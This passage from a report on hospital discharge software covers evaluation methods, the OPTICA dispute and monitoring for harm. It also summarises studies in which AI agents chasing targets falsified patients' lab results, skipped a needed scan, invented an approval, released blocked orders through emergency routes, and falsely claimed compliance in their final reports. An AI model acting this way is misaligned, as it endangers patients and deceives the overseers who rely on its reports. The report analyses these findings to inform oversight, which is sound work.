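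A badly chosen reward can also keep patients in hospital too long. *medR* (2026) describes software that learned treatment decisions for patients on ventilators or kidney machines. When given a simple reward for stability, it kept patients safe but no better, instead of moving them towards discharge. The remedy was to reward improvement in a patient's condition rather than each stable hour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) lists a diabetes simulator in which a policy sacrificed patients' health to reduce treatment costs.

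Software can also search through management rules. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit a simulated hospital's rules on bonuses, capacity and responses to incentives, and kept the versions that scored best. When profit was the only goal, the search raised the rate of up-coding (recording patients as sicker than they are to increase payment) from 0.76 to 0.81. With a mixed goal that penalised unsafe waits, up-coding and rejected patients, the best rules resulted in no up-coding and left the hospital with about three-quarters of the funds it had when seeking only profit.

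Only part of the improvement came from the language model, because the best of the starting rules already had no up-coding. The search mainly reduced rejections, and it found no comparable rules when it started from neutral ones. In separate tests without the search, stricter billing audits reduced up-coding but led the simulated staff to favour simpler patients. Allocating spare capacity by team performance scores lengthened waits, because the capacity did not go to the longest queues.

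### Language-model agents with a score to reach

A language-model agent can run commands and use software tools by itself until it finishes a task. It may find a shortcut without thousands of attempts, because it can read the script that calculates its score.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested this in 40 simulated workplaces, 19 of them in health care or drug research. Each agent received a task, a set of rules and a performance target that conflicted with the rules. A panel of language models judged whether the agent had deliberately put the target ahead of the rules. An updated version of the study covers 12 models, most of them from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in none of its 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 broke them in 21% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%.

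Four of the healthcare tasks show what the violations looked like.

| Target | What one agent did | Runs with a violation, all models |
|---|---|---|
| A green score for the cost of tests | Left out a CT scan that the patient probably needed | 15 of 24 |
| A high patient-satisfaction score | Raised the recorded scores of the least satisfied patients | 15 of 24 |
| 50 patients invited to a drug trial | Changed 25 patients' laboratory results so that they qualified | 9 of 24 |
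| Higher billing income | Rewrote the programs that assign and check billing codes | 4 of 24 |

The patient who needed a scan had severe abdominal pain and a fever, which can be signs of a surgical emergency. One agent, Qwen3.6-27B, found that a green score required tests costing $500 or less, so it ordered $450 of blood and urine tests instead of the scan. A larger model from the same family included the scan, even though this gave it a red score.

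Softer wording reduced violations only a little. Across the models, agents broke rules in 34% of runs when the instructions demanded the target and in 29% when they described it as desirable. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the violations, because seven of the 11 models that broke rules later rated at least 82% of their own violations as unethical.

Li and colleagues deliberately built conflicts and loopholes into the tasks, so these percentages do not predict how often an agent would misbehave in a hospital. No human checked the judges' scores. Newer models have since come out, and they are not always safer. The violation rate rose from 6% for GPT-5.1 to 21% for GPT-5.5.

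Hospitals keep many of their rules in policy documents, where an agent has to find them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 97 tasks at seven invented organisations, including a regional health system. An agent could complete each task only by breaking a rule, so the right response was to stop and report.

| Where the agent learned the rule | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
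|---|---|---|
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| The user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The pressure was an instruction to finish the task, plus automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped. When agents broke document rules under pressure, they had almost always opened the rule first, and in 89% of a sample of these cases they had written it down before acting. The choice of model mattered even more, with violation rates for these rules under pressure ranging from 1% to 90%.

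Agents most often got round a rule by using an emergency option meant for other situations. One agent recorded a finance chief's approval that nobody had given. Lee and colleagues also examined the final reports from 178 runs in which agents broke a rule only under pressure, and found that 60 falsely claimed compliance. A hospital therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

A hospital could put its most important rules in the agent's instructions and leave out any order to finish at all costs. But it has too many rules to repeat them all, and agents sometimes broke even the rules that users stated. The software should therefore block actions such as discharging a patient without a confirmed carer, even through emergency options. When the software stopped one agent from signing off orders in someone else's name, the agent released them through the emergency route. Lee and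 colleagues gave their agents nobody to ask for help, so an agent that could message a nurse might break fewer rules.

The most detailed evidence on when this behaviour begins comes from programming. *SimHack* (2026) follows 325 training runs in which models practised programming problems and some learned to score well by cheating. When cheating took hold depended partly on the model's initial tendency to cheat, but also on the training method and chance. Allowing more attempts at each problem made cheating start sooner, and moving from easy problems to hard ones made it worse. A hospital that trains an agent further on its own targets should therefore test it again afterwards, even if the original model behaved well.

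Those runs included more than 19 million attempts. A hospital with 100 admissions a day would need over 500 years to see as many patients, so an agent is unlikely to learn to cheat in the same way on a live ward. It could still learn in a simulator, or work out the shortcut by reading how the hospital calculates the score. The coding results apply best to tasks where the score comes from a computer record that the agent can change.

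### Searching for causes and leaving the changes to people

Software can also search for the causes of long stays without being able to shorten them. Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, tried this at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. A language model read the notes of patients who had stayed between 4 and 20 days for one of five common reasons, such as sepsis or stroke. It listed possible causes of delay in their care that the hospital could change, with quotations for and against each. Clinicians then rated the suggestions on a five-point scale.

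The model's rating was within one point of the clinician's in 76.7% of 287 comparisons. That is a loose standard, since two people picking numbers at random would be within a point of each other 52% of the time. But on the 18 suggestions that all six clinicians rated, they agreed with each other no more often than the model agreed with them. The model was within a point of a clinician 77.8% of the time, and pairs of clinicians were within a point of each other 72.6% of the time.

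The clinicians also led the team to change its question. The team first asked what had lengthened the total stay, and tried to set a minimum number of hours for a delay to count. This did not match how clinicians judged the cases, partly because delays can overlap. After repeated discussions, the team instead asked what had slowed a patient's progress through each part of her care. Nothing in software that simply maximised the hours saved would have prompted this change of goal.

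The team then ran the model on 500 stays, which took about half an hour. The hospital had earlier spent about 100 hours on 25 patients and identified six types of problem, including slow specialist consultations and poor discharge planning. The model found all six, as well as six new themes, such as late conversations about what seriously ill patients wanted from their care.

Clinicians rated only the causes the model suggested, so the study doesn't show how many the model missed. They also saw the model's evidence while rating, which may have swayed them. The ratings also don't show that fixing a cause would shorten anyone's stay. But a wrong suggestion only takes up some of the hospital's investigation time. It does not send a patient home early, because no output goes directly into patient care. The hospital plans to design and test changes based on the findings.

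### How a gaming agent differs from gaming staff

An agent can work much faster than staff. In the drug-trial task, the agent changed 25 patients' records with a single command, while a person using the usual screens would have had to open them one by one.

Gaming at the New Zealand hospitals grew over several years and varied with local managers. In contrast, a health system that installs the same agent in 12 hospitals could introduce the same shortcut in all of them on the same day. This uniformity might make the problem easier to detect, but it would also leave no unaffected hospitals for comparison.

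Even so, good behaviour in one task does not guarantee it in another. Li and colleagues gave agents two similar jobs checking experimental results against a threshold. Agents broke rules in 67% of runs when the results were for a journal article, but in only 4.5% when they were for a grant renewal. An agent might likewise report emergency waits honestly but misreport discharge delays.

An agent's reasons can be easier to see than a nurse's, because its log may contain both the rule and the decision to ignore it, while staff rarely write down that they are stopping a clock. Policies learned by reinforcement learning come with no stated reasons. Cheng and colleagues converted theirs into decision trees to make the logic visible, but each tree had 150 to 300 nodes, which is a lot for a ward manager to check.

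Staff also have a professional duty to patients, can lose their licence, and see the patients their decisions affect. These pressures did not prevent gaming in New Zealand, but some clinicians there resisted it. Some models refuse harmful shortcuts too, as the one that ordered the CT scan did. But a supplier can replace a model overnight with one that is less likely to refuse, and the hospital may not know.

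### How much hospitals let software do

Staff still make the decisions with the patient-flow systems at Samsung Medical Center and Hartford HealthCare, and with GE HealthCare's new one. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) proposes a more autonomous system, in which a central program would coordinate specialist agents for work such as bed management and discharge planning. Its prototype uses a conventional triage-risk model and no live language model, so it provides little evidence of how such agents would behave.

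In experiments, learned policies have raised their reward while delays grew, and agents have falsified health records in a test environment. It is an extrapolation to say that an agent would harm patients on a real ward to shorten their stays. This is least convincing when a discharge needs a doctor's signature, a nurse and an ambulance crew, since any of these people could object. It is more convincing when an agent can edit discharge-ready dates or the reasons for delay, because it could improve the hospital's figures without moving a patient or anyone at the bedside noticing.

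## Testing whether a deployed tool helped

Comparing a hospital's delays before and after staff start using discharge software can show a large improvement even when the software has done nothing, because delays also change for other reasons.

Suppose a group of hospitals starts using a tool, and over the next year their delay days, the days patients spend in hospital after they are ready to leave, fall from 100 a week to 85. Over the same year, delay days at hospitals without the tool fall from 100 a week to 86. If the first group would have improved as much as the second without the tool, the tool accounts for only 1 of the 15 delay days saved each week, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

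A comparison group can also reveal a benefit that does not show up in a before-and-after figure. If delays at the other hospitals had risen to 110 while those at hospitals using the tool stayed at 100, the tool might have prevented 10 delay days a week. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change among non-users from the change among users. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. An analyst cannot observe what would have happened, but can check whether delays in the two groups moved together in earlier years.

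### What else can make delays fall

Delays may already have been falling before a tool was installed. Suppose a hospital has 100 delay days in one month and one fewer every month after that. It installs a tool after a year. The monthly average is 94.5 in the year before and 82.5 in the year after, a fall of 12.7% that would have happened without the tool.

The average delay may fall after a tool is deployed because the mix of patients has changed. Suppose 20 patients in every 100 need a care-home place and wait ten days for it, while the other 80 wait one day each. The average delay is 2.8 days. If only 15 in 100 need a care home the following year, the average falls 16%, to 2.35 days, even though each kind of patient waits as long as before.

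A hospital may also have bought the tool after an unusually bad year. Managers are most likely to buy discharge software then, and, as with readmission rates, a more ordinary year tends to follow. If a hospital's delay days usually average 100 a week and it buys the tool after a year at 110, a return to normal would look like a 9% improvement. A comparison group doesn't fully solve this problem, because the hospitals that saw no need for the tool may not have had a bad year to recover from.

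Managers who buy discharge software often introduce other reforms with it. This matters for *Machine-learning-based hospital discharge predictions* (2020), a Johns Hopkins University study that links shorter stays to predictions used in multidisciplinary rounds, where doctors, nurses and other staff review their patients together. Such meetings can shorten stays by themselves. To isolate the value of the predictions, a hospital would need to compare wards that use them in these meetings with wards that hold the same meetings without them.

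### Hartford's gain depends on its comparison units

At Hartford HealthCare, Na and colleagues compared 15 hospital units that were fully using the prediction tool in early 2023 with 12 that had not finished introducing it. All the units treated general medical or heart patients. The researchers used data from mid-January to mid-April of each year so that seasonal changes would not distort the result.

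| Year | Average stay in the 15 units using the tool by 2023 | Average stay in the 12 comparison units |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.76 days | 4.96 days |
| 2022 | 5.10 days | 5.40 days |
| 2023 | 4.98 days | 5.85 days |

Between 2021 and 2023, stays lengthened by 0.22 days in the units with the tool and by 0.89 days in the comparison units. The estimated benefit is the difference, 0.67 days. The journal version, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare*, gives 0.63 days. It also reports that doctors began the administrative work of discharge earlier. This makes the result more believable, because it suggests how the tool could have reduced waiting without shortening the time patients had to recover.

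The estimate assumes that, without the tool, stays in the 15 units would also have grown by 0.89 days. If they would have grown by only half as much, the benefit shrinks to about 0.2 days. Checking this assumption would require comparing how stays changed in both groups between two years when nobody used the tool. The data include only one such year, 2021, because five of the 15 units were already piloting the tool in 2022.

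Hartford also did not choose the units at random. It started with doctors who championed the tool, then extended it to three hospitals chosen partly because they were willing to experiment. Enthusiastic units may have been better than others at controlling length of stay even without the software. But a few doctors in the comparison units had access to the predictions, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

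The people who built the tool also evaluated it. Na and colleagues include university researchers, hospital staff and a consultant from the firm that worked on the project. They call their analysis descriptive and are open about its limits, but an independent team might have made many of the choices differently, such as which units to compare.

Hartford's decision to expand the tool rested on weaker evidence. Its finance department made a simple before-and-after comparison of the pilot at the main hospital and estimated a gain of about $711,000 a year. After the wider rollout, Na and colleagues projected a benefit of $55 million to $72 million a year in their preprint, then lowered it to $52 million to $67 million in the journal version. The preprint's lower figure is the product of 49,424 patients, 0.67 days saved per patient and an average cost of $1,661 a day. But a patient's last day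 in hospital usually costs less than an average day, and a hospital doesn't pay its nurses less when a bed is briefly empty, so the actual savings could be much smaller.

Both versions say that combining the model's predictions with doctors' own enables more discharges and fewer readmissions, but the readmission figures do not show what happened once staff began to act on the model's alerts. They come from January to April 2022, before the models went into routine use. Among patients who went home, those the model would have flagged as likely to leave had a 30-day readmission rate 3.07 percentage points lower than the rest, and a seven-day rate 1.13 points lower. So the model's predictions could be used to identify patients who were safer to send home.

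Similarly, the "more discharges" were patients who went home anyway. Doctors had failed to predict some of the discharges in the next 48 hours, and adding the model's alerts would have caught between 10 and 28.7 more in every 100. To test for harm, Hartford could compare readmissions and deaths in the same 27 units over the same three years. The comparison should include patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice, whom the length-of-stay analysis leaves out.

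### One hospital group without a comparison, and one with

Virtua Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, began using a discharge model in 2023. The model estimates each patient's discharge date once, 18 hours after admission, and staff see the estimate beside their own when they discuss the patient. Virtua measures success in excess days, the days patients stay beyond the typical length for their diagnosis. Excess days fell by 13,883, or 18.96%, between 2022 and 2023. That is roughly a third of a day per patient if the group treats about 40,000 such patients a year, as the number of predictions suggests.

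Virtua's own analysts helped build and evaluate the model, and this result only compares one year with the next. They attribute the fall to the model together with other technology introduced at the time. The year 2022 also began with the Omicron wave of covid, which may have made it an unusually bad year to start from.

Excess days can also fall without anyone going home sooner. Diagnoses that Medicare considers more serious have longer typical stays, so excess days fall if staff record more of them. There is no evidence that Virtua did this, but an evaluation could rule it out by also reporting the raw length of stay. Recording patients as sicker can lower a readmission ratio in the same way.

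Bradford Royal Infirmary, in the north of England, opened a command centre where staff use software to track beds and patients across the hospital. Researchers compared its results with those of hospitals in nearby Calderdale and Huddersfield, which had no such centre. Deaths fell at both sites over the period, and the researchers found little that they could attribute to the system. Without the comparison, the hospital could have reported that its command centre saved lives.

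### What NHS England claimed for OPTICA

In 2026 a dispute over this kind of evidence for OPTICA, the Optimised Patient Tracking and Intelligent Choices Application, became national news in England. The HSJ correspondent Joe Talora reports that the tool came from an idea at the North Tees and Hartlepool hospital trust. It is now part of the Federated Data Platform, software that connects records held in separate NHS systems. A consortium led by the American company Palantir supplies the platform (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*).

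OPTICA is mainly a tracking tool. NHS England's *Discharge planning (OPTICA)* describes lists of patients with their outstanding discharge tasks, and reports on the state of the hospital's beds. A nurse can see, for example, that a patient still needs her medicines and a social worker's visit. The dispute does not test whether AI can predict discharges, although some newspapers call OPTICA an AI tool. It is relevant because anyone trying to prove that a prediction tool helped would face the same problems.

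NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) lists 25 trusts (organisations that run one or more NHS hospitals) that were benefiting from OPTICA at the end of March 2026. After these trusts introduced the tool, average delay days fell by 13.58% for patients who stayed more than seven days, 13.82% for those who stayed more than 14, and 15.25% for those who stayed 21 or more. The three figures are not independent, because everyone in the 21-day group is also in the other two.

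The site also says that 348,084 patients left hospital with OPTICA's help. NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* defines these as patients with at least one task recorded in the tool when they left. Nearly all would have left eventually without it, so this number measures how much staff used OPTICA, not how much time it saved.

To calculate the percentages, NHS England compares the 12 months before a trust adopted the tool with the most recent 12 months, without a comparison group. For a trust that adopted it early, more than a year can pass between the two periods, which leaves plenty of time for other things to change. When a trust has less than a year of data after adoption, NHS England uses whatever there is. If a trust had data only for April to September, NHS England would be comparing a spring and summer with a full year that included a winter.

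NHS England also counts adoption from three months after the tool goes live, so the "before" year includes the first three months of use. If the tool works from the first day, this makes it look less effective than it is. If introducing the tool disrupts the wards for a few weeks, this inflates the baseline and makes the later improvement look larger.

### The Health Foundation's comparison

The Health Foundation, an independent charity and think tank, compared trusts that used OPTICA with trusts that did not. In a letter to the statistics regulator, it reported no meaningful difference in either levels of delay or trends (Health Foundation, 2026). Discharge performance at the OPTICA trusts had been improving gradually before they adopted the tool, and it kept improving at about the same rate afterwards.

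The charity wrote that staff may value OPTICA and that the tool may have other benefits, but that it could find no measurable improvement in discharges.

In reply to a freedom of information request, the UK Statistics Authority (2026) set out three differences between NHS England's analysis and the Health Foundation's. NHS England included only patients with long stays, while the Health Foundation included all patients. NHS England compared trusts with their own past, while the Health Foundation compared users of the tool with non-users. NHS England counted delay days, while the Health Foundation looked at the beds that delayed patients occupied.

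The last difference probably matters least. Every delay day is also a bed day, so the two measures should move roughly together over a year. The difference in patients is more serious. *Hospitals See ‘No Notable Improvement’ After Using Palantir Tool* (Childs, 2026) reports that an NHS England analysis seen by the Financial Times covered only long stays, on the grounds that OPTICA was designed mainly for complex patients. If it was, an analysis of all patients could make a real benefit look smaller. Palantir similarly complained that the Health Foundation had misunderstood what the tool does.

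Steve Black, a former NHS data scientist whom Childs also quotes, objected that a discharge tool should be judged by whether it helps manage all discharges and free more beds. His objection is a strong one, because if a nurse spends an afternoon on a patient who has waited a month, someone else may have to wait another day.

NHS England had figures with a comparison group but had not published them. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims*, describes an internal report from late 2025. Delay days among long-stay patients had fallen by 14.1% to 14.9% at trusts with OPTICA and risen by 2.9% to 3.5% at trusts without it. The gap of about 17 or 18 percentage points would be impressive. For patients whom staff managed directly through the tool, the fall was 28%. This figure is the weakest of the three because staff decide which patients to enter and may choose those whose delays they can reduce.

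This report is hard to reconcile with the Health Foundation's findings. Long-stay patients probably account for most delay days, because anyone delayed for a week has been in hospital for at least a week. If they account for 70 of every 100, a 17-point advantage for them would leave OPTICA trusts with about 12 fewer delay days per 100 than other trusts. The Health Foundation should have been able to detect a difference of that size. For the totals to be equal, delay days among the remaining patients would have had to rise by 40%, from 30 to 42.

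Delays may have shifted from one group to the other, or the analyses may have covered different trusts and months. The Health Foundation's comparison is more persuasive for now, because the foundation has published its analysis and has no stake in the tool. NHS England's unpublished figures deserve less weight until outsiders can check them. Outsiders would need to know, among other things, which months NHS England used as "before" and "after" for trusts that never adopted OPTICA, since those trusts have no start date.

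### The hospital in the case study

NHS England also promoted OPTICA with stories from individual trusts. One of these, *Digital technology supporting faster discharge in the North East*, reports that the South Tyneside and Sunderland trust cut its monthly delay days for long-stay patients by 37%. The Health Foundation found that the same trust's discharge performance became markedly worse after it adopted the tool.

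Both findings could be accurate. The case study dates adoption to December 2023, and its figures stop in February 2024, so they cover about three months of use. The Health Foundation analysed the trend over time for all patients. An early improvement among long-stay patients could have faded, or the trust's other patients could have waited longer.

Even the start date is uncertain. A director at the trust credited the tool with improvements over the previous 18 months, which does not fit well with adoption in December 2023 and an article written the following year. If staff were already using OPTICA in some form during 2023, the "before" period includes some use of the tool.

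When the trust introduced OPTICA, ward staff also began to discuss discharge earlier in each patient's stay, and a team of hospital and social care workers returned to the wards to promote sending people home. The 37% fall could come from any of these three changes, and earlier conversations about discharge seem at least as likely to shorten delays as OPTICA's better list of tasks.

### What the regulator did

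In June 2026, NHS England added a sentence to its methods page saying that the before-and-after figures could not show cause and effect. Many readers took this as a retreat. Members of the public and journalists then complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks how UK public bodies use statistics. NHS England replied that it had never claimed to have shown causation and was only making this clearer.

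The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026) welcomed the new sentence and asked NHS England to do more. NHS England agreed to put the warning on the main page beside the figures, to label before-and-after comparisons clearly in its publicity, and to explain that trusts write their own case studies. It also agreed to plan the release of results for individual trusts and to keep looking for ways to include comparison groups. The regulator wanted statisticians to have more influence over what press offices and ministers say, and said it would monitor future uses of the figures.

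The Health Foundation released its analysis on the same day, 22 July. In its reply, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) wrote that the contradictory claims were confusing the public. By then NHS England had added the warning to its OPTICA figures and invited the Health Foundation's analysts to comment on the design of an independent evaluation.

The regulator did not decide which analysis was right and did no calculations of its own. Its intervention made the claims more honest but no better supported. A headline figure of 13.58% with a warning underneath still gives most readers the impression that the tool cut delays by that much.

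### The independent evaluation

NHS England has paid Imperial College London £700,000 for a three-year evaluation of the platform, according to Digital Health's *Imperial College Projects wins contract to evaluate FDP* (2026). OPTICA is one of the first two products the team will study. Imperial College London's *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), still a draft, sets out a much stronger design than the before-and-after comparisons behind the existing figures.

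Its main method is an interrupted time series. For each trust, the analysts fit a line to the months before the tool arrived, extend it, and check whether later months fall below it. For the hospital whose delays were already falling by one a month, the extended line predicts an average of 82.5 in the following year. The actual average is also 82.5, so the method correctly shows no effect, whereas the simple comparison showed a 12.7% improvement.

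If a national policy started in the same month that a trust adopted OPTICA, the analysts could still mistake the policy's effect for the tool's. This is less likely because trusts adopted OPTICA at different times, and one event can't explain a drop that follows each of many start dates. Where the data allow, the team will also compare trusts that use the tool with similar trusts that don't. It will include trusts where the rollout went slowly, so that the results don't come only from enthusiasts, and will agree its analysis plan before looking at the outcomes.

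If there are no suitable data from other trusts, the team plans to compare specialties that use the tool a lot with specialties in the same trust that use it little. This is a much weaker test, because a well-run department may be better both at using software and at getting patients home.

The plan covers harm less fully than benefit. The team will check readmissions where it has the data, mainly to make sure that shorter stays are a real gain. It does not plan to put a monetary value on outcomes such as deaths and complications, which it considers too indirectly linked to what the software does. This is a reasonable way to avoid overclaiming lives saved, but the value-for-money figure may also leave out any deaths the software contributes to.

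The final report is due in April 2029. EveryDoctor, which campaigns against Palantir's NHS contract, reports in *Palantir and the NHS* that on 16 November 2026 a health minister announced an extension of the contract to March 2029 while the government invites new bids. The full results will therefore arrive a month after the extended contract ends, and probably after the government has chosen what comes next.

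### Drawing lots for who starts first

Hartford, Virtua and the trusts with OPTICA did not choose at random who got the tool. Imperial's strategy says that random allocation is neither feasible nor appropriate for a platform that trusts are already introducing. This is true of the trusts that already have it. But in May 2026, 139 trusts were using some part of the platform and only about 25 were using OPTICA, so NHS England could still randomise the order in which the others start using OPTICA.

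In a stepped-wedge trial, sites start using a tool on staggered dates assigned at random. Suppose 12 trusts are ready to begin, and the installation team can handle three at a time. The trusts draw lots for four starting dates, with three trusts starting on each.

| Trusts | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December | January–March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
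| Group 2 | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Group 3 | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| Group 4 | No tool | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

Every trust eventually gets the tool, which makes the trial easier to accept than one that leaves half of them without it. From April to December, some trusts have the tool while others are still waiting, so the analysts can compare them in the same season and under the same national policies. All 12 trusts wanted the tool and their starting order is random, so the keenest trusts and those coming out of a terrible winter should be spread across the groups.

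Hartford's 15 units started on different dates between July 2022 and January 2023. Hartford could have drawn lots for the order with almost no extra effort, and there would then be no reason to suspect that the early units went first because they were better run.

A lottery works poorly with only a few hospitals, however many patients they have. If it picks two of four hospitals to start first, there are only six possible draws, so a useless tool has a one-in-six chance of going to the two that were about to improve most anyway. If it picks six of 12, there are 924 possible draws, so the chance of the tool going to the six that were about to improve most is only one in 924.

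Randomising wards within one hospital gives a larger sample, but wards affect each other. Suppose two wards share ten home-care places a week and normally get five each. If a tool prompts one ward to apply sooner, it might get seven and leave three for the other. Delays would get shorter on the first ward and longer on the second, and the trial would show a large benefit even though the number of patients going home each week was still ten. Something similar may have happened at Hartford, if the units with the tool competed with the comparison units for case managers or nursing-home places. It is safer to randomise whole hospitals that do not share care providers, and to check the total for each area.

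The organisers should choose the main outcome before the trial starts. If they test ten unrelated measures, a useless tool has a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual threshold. For a discharge tool, a good main outcome would be delay days per 100 admissions, counting all patients, which would answer Black's objection. A second outcome could cover the complex patients the tool is meant to help.

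The organisers should define that group by what staff know at admission, such as age and frailty, and not by how long patients stay. Suppose the group is patients who stay more than a week, and its three members stay 8, 12 and 25 days, including delays of 2, 4 and 12 days. Their average delay is six days. A tool then gets the first patient home as soon as she is ready, after six days. She drops out of the group, so its average delay rises to eight days and the tool appears to have made things worse.

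The organisers should also choose the measures of harm in advance, and count all returns to hospital and all deaths, not just readmissions. But a trial large enough to measure delays may be too small to detect a slight rise in deaths.

The analysis should also keep each hospital in the group it was randomly assigned to, whether or not its staff use the tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting*, relays a Guardian report that 29 trusts on NHS England's list of beneficiaries say they don't use the platform. If a third of the hospitals assigned a tool ignored it, and it cut delays by 12% in the rest, the measured effect would be about 8%. That is the right figure for someone deciding whether to buy the tool for every hospital, because some of those hospitals will ignore it too. Leaving out the non-users would bias the comparison again, because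 the hospitals too stretched to use a new tool are probably the ones where delays are getting worse.

The trial in the table takes 15 months. If it began in 2027, NHS England could have the results before the current contract ends.

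## Looking for hidden harm and deciding who can stop the system

Discharge software can show a benefit within months while the deaths it causes stay hidden for years. A hospital knows how long a patient stayed as soon as she leaves, but she may get worse weeks later, at home or in another hospital. Even with complete records of every patient's outcome, a small rise in deaths would take far longer to detect than a shorter stay.

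### Why the benefit shows first

Suppose a hospital uses new software for a random half of its patients, and it shortens their average stay by 0.3 days. Individual stays vary widely, with a standard deviation of 5 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs

patients per group = 2 × 7.85 × 5² / 0.3² ≈ 4,400

The 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842. The first number sets the 5% level and the second sets the 80% chance.

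Now suppose the software also raises deaths within 30 days from 8% to 8.5%. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the variance is the chance that it happens times the chance that it doesn't, so the hospital needs

patients per group = 7.85 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.085 × 0.915) / 0.005² ≈ 47,500

A hospital with 100 admissions a day would have enough patients for the first comparison in about three months. The second would take two years and seven months, and about 240 extra patients would die in that time. A hospital with 30 admissions a day would need nearly nine years for the second comparison, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

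If the larger hospital stops its trial after three months, it has only a 13% chance of detecting the rise in deaths, so a result of "no significant increase in deaths" would offer very little reassurance. Even if the observed death rate were exactly 8% in both groups, the margin of error would be 1.1 percentage points either way, and the software could still be causing up to 50 deaths among 4,400 patients.

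In this example, the software saves 1,320 bed days and causes 22 deaths for every 4,400 patients. At 600 bed days per death, the value estimated earlier from the American heart attack study, those deaths are equivalent to 13,200 bed days, ten times the number saved.

Pooling data from twelve hospitals of the larger size would cover 95,000 patients in under three months. A trial that randomised whole hospitals would need more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Counting events that happen more often reduces the number needed. In the earlier invented cohort, where returns and deaths together rose from 30% to 34%, about 2,100 patients per group would be enough.

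### What to check, and in what order

A hospital doesn't have to wait for a significant rise in deaths to look for the specific ways hurried discharge would hurt people. It can start with what happened to patients and then look for the reasons.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deaths and returns, including at other hospitals | Both rise among patients the software affects | A bad flu season, which would affect other patients too |
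| 2. Work done outside the hospital | More emergency calls and unplanned GP contacts in the week after discharge | Staff now tell patients whom to call, and they call earlier |
| 3. Coding and who is counted | Patients have more recorded illnesses, but their ages and first blood tests are unchanged | Staff have learned to record illnesses they used to miss |
| 4. Results by age, frailty, language and income | Returns rise in one group only | Chance, especially in a small group |
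| 5. Randomly chosen discharges | Patients went home without help they needed | The patient understood the risk and wanted to leave |
| 6. Confidential reports from staff | Staff on several wards describe pressure to meet the software's date | A new reporting route brings out old complaints |

The first check requires linking two sets of records. England's national data show admissions and deaths wherever they occur, but not which patients a discharge tool affected. The hospital has that information. NHS England's *FDP Local DPIA Template (Identifiable Direct Care)* (2025) makes local organisations such as trusts the controllers of the data in OPTICA, the discharge-tracking tool, and states that NHS England has no access to that data. A trust that wants to know what happened to its patients elsewhere should therefore arrange the link before launch, while it can still collect a year of results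 without the tool.

For the third check, the hospital can account for every patient who arrived. If inpatient readmissions fall, some patients who returned may be in observation beds instead. If discharges cluster just before a time limit, auditors should compare the recorded discharge times with the last entry in each patient's nursing notes.

Looking at groups of patients separately can reveal harm much sooner than looking at the overall average. Suppose one patient in ten needs an interpreter, and the software raises returns in this group from 20% to 26% because nobody has time to explain the medicines. If everyone else's rate stays at 20%, the hospital's overall rate rises to only 20.6%, and detecting that would take about 70,500 patients on each side of the comparison. Comparing only patients who need an interpreter would take about 770 on each side. The hospital would find that many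 among about 7,700 patients of all kinds. But testing many groups brings false alarms, just as testing many outcomes does, so the hospital should choose the groups beforehand and repeat the test on new patients if a result is worrying.

Auditors may need sensitive data to look for hidden harm. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment widened the legal basis in the European Union for using such data to detect and correct bias. Organisations must protect the data and show that they strictly need it. The amendment does not require anyone to look for bias.

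### Who does the work after an early discharge

The best-known warning is *The Care of Elderly Patients with Hip Fracture* (Fitzgerald, Moore and Dittus, 1988), which compared patients at one American hospital before and after Medicare switched to fixed payments. The average stay fell from 21.9 days to 12.6. Patients had fewer physiotherapy sessions, and the furthest they walked before leaving fell from 27 metres to 11. The share who went to a nursing home rose from 38% to 60%, and the share still in one a year later rose from 9% to 33%.

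This hospital had done very well on length of stay. A check on readmissions or deaths might not have found the problem either, because a patient who never goes home again can still be alive and out of hospital. The study compares two periods at a single hospital, so other changes in local care may explain part of the difference. The RAND studies of the same payment change found no overall rise in deaths, but death rates don't measure whether people could still walk.

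Early discharge has worked better when a team continues the care at home. *Early supported discharge services for people with acute stroke* (Langhorne and Baylan, 2017) combined 17 randomised trials covering 2,422 patients, most with moderate disability. Rehabilitation at home shortened hospital stays by about five and a half days. About five fewer patients in every 100 died or depended on others for daily care afterwards, and there was no clear difference in their carers' health or mood.

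A discharge tool saves the same number of bed days whether a team like this visits the patient or her daughter takes a week off work. In the opening example, the software saves 300 bed days for every 1,000 patients. If a relative provides five hours of help on each of those days, families do 1,500 hours of unpaid work. No hospital database records this work, so the hospital has to ask the families about it. It can also ask GPs, the ambulance service and care homes for their contacts with recently discharged patients, separating planned visits from calls for help.

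### Asking patients, carers and staff

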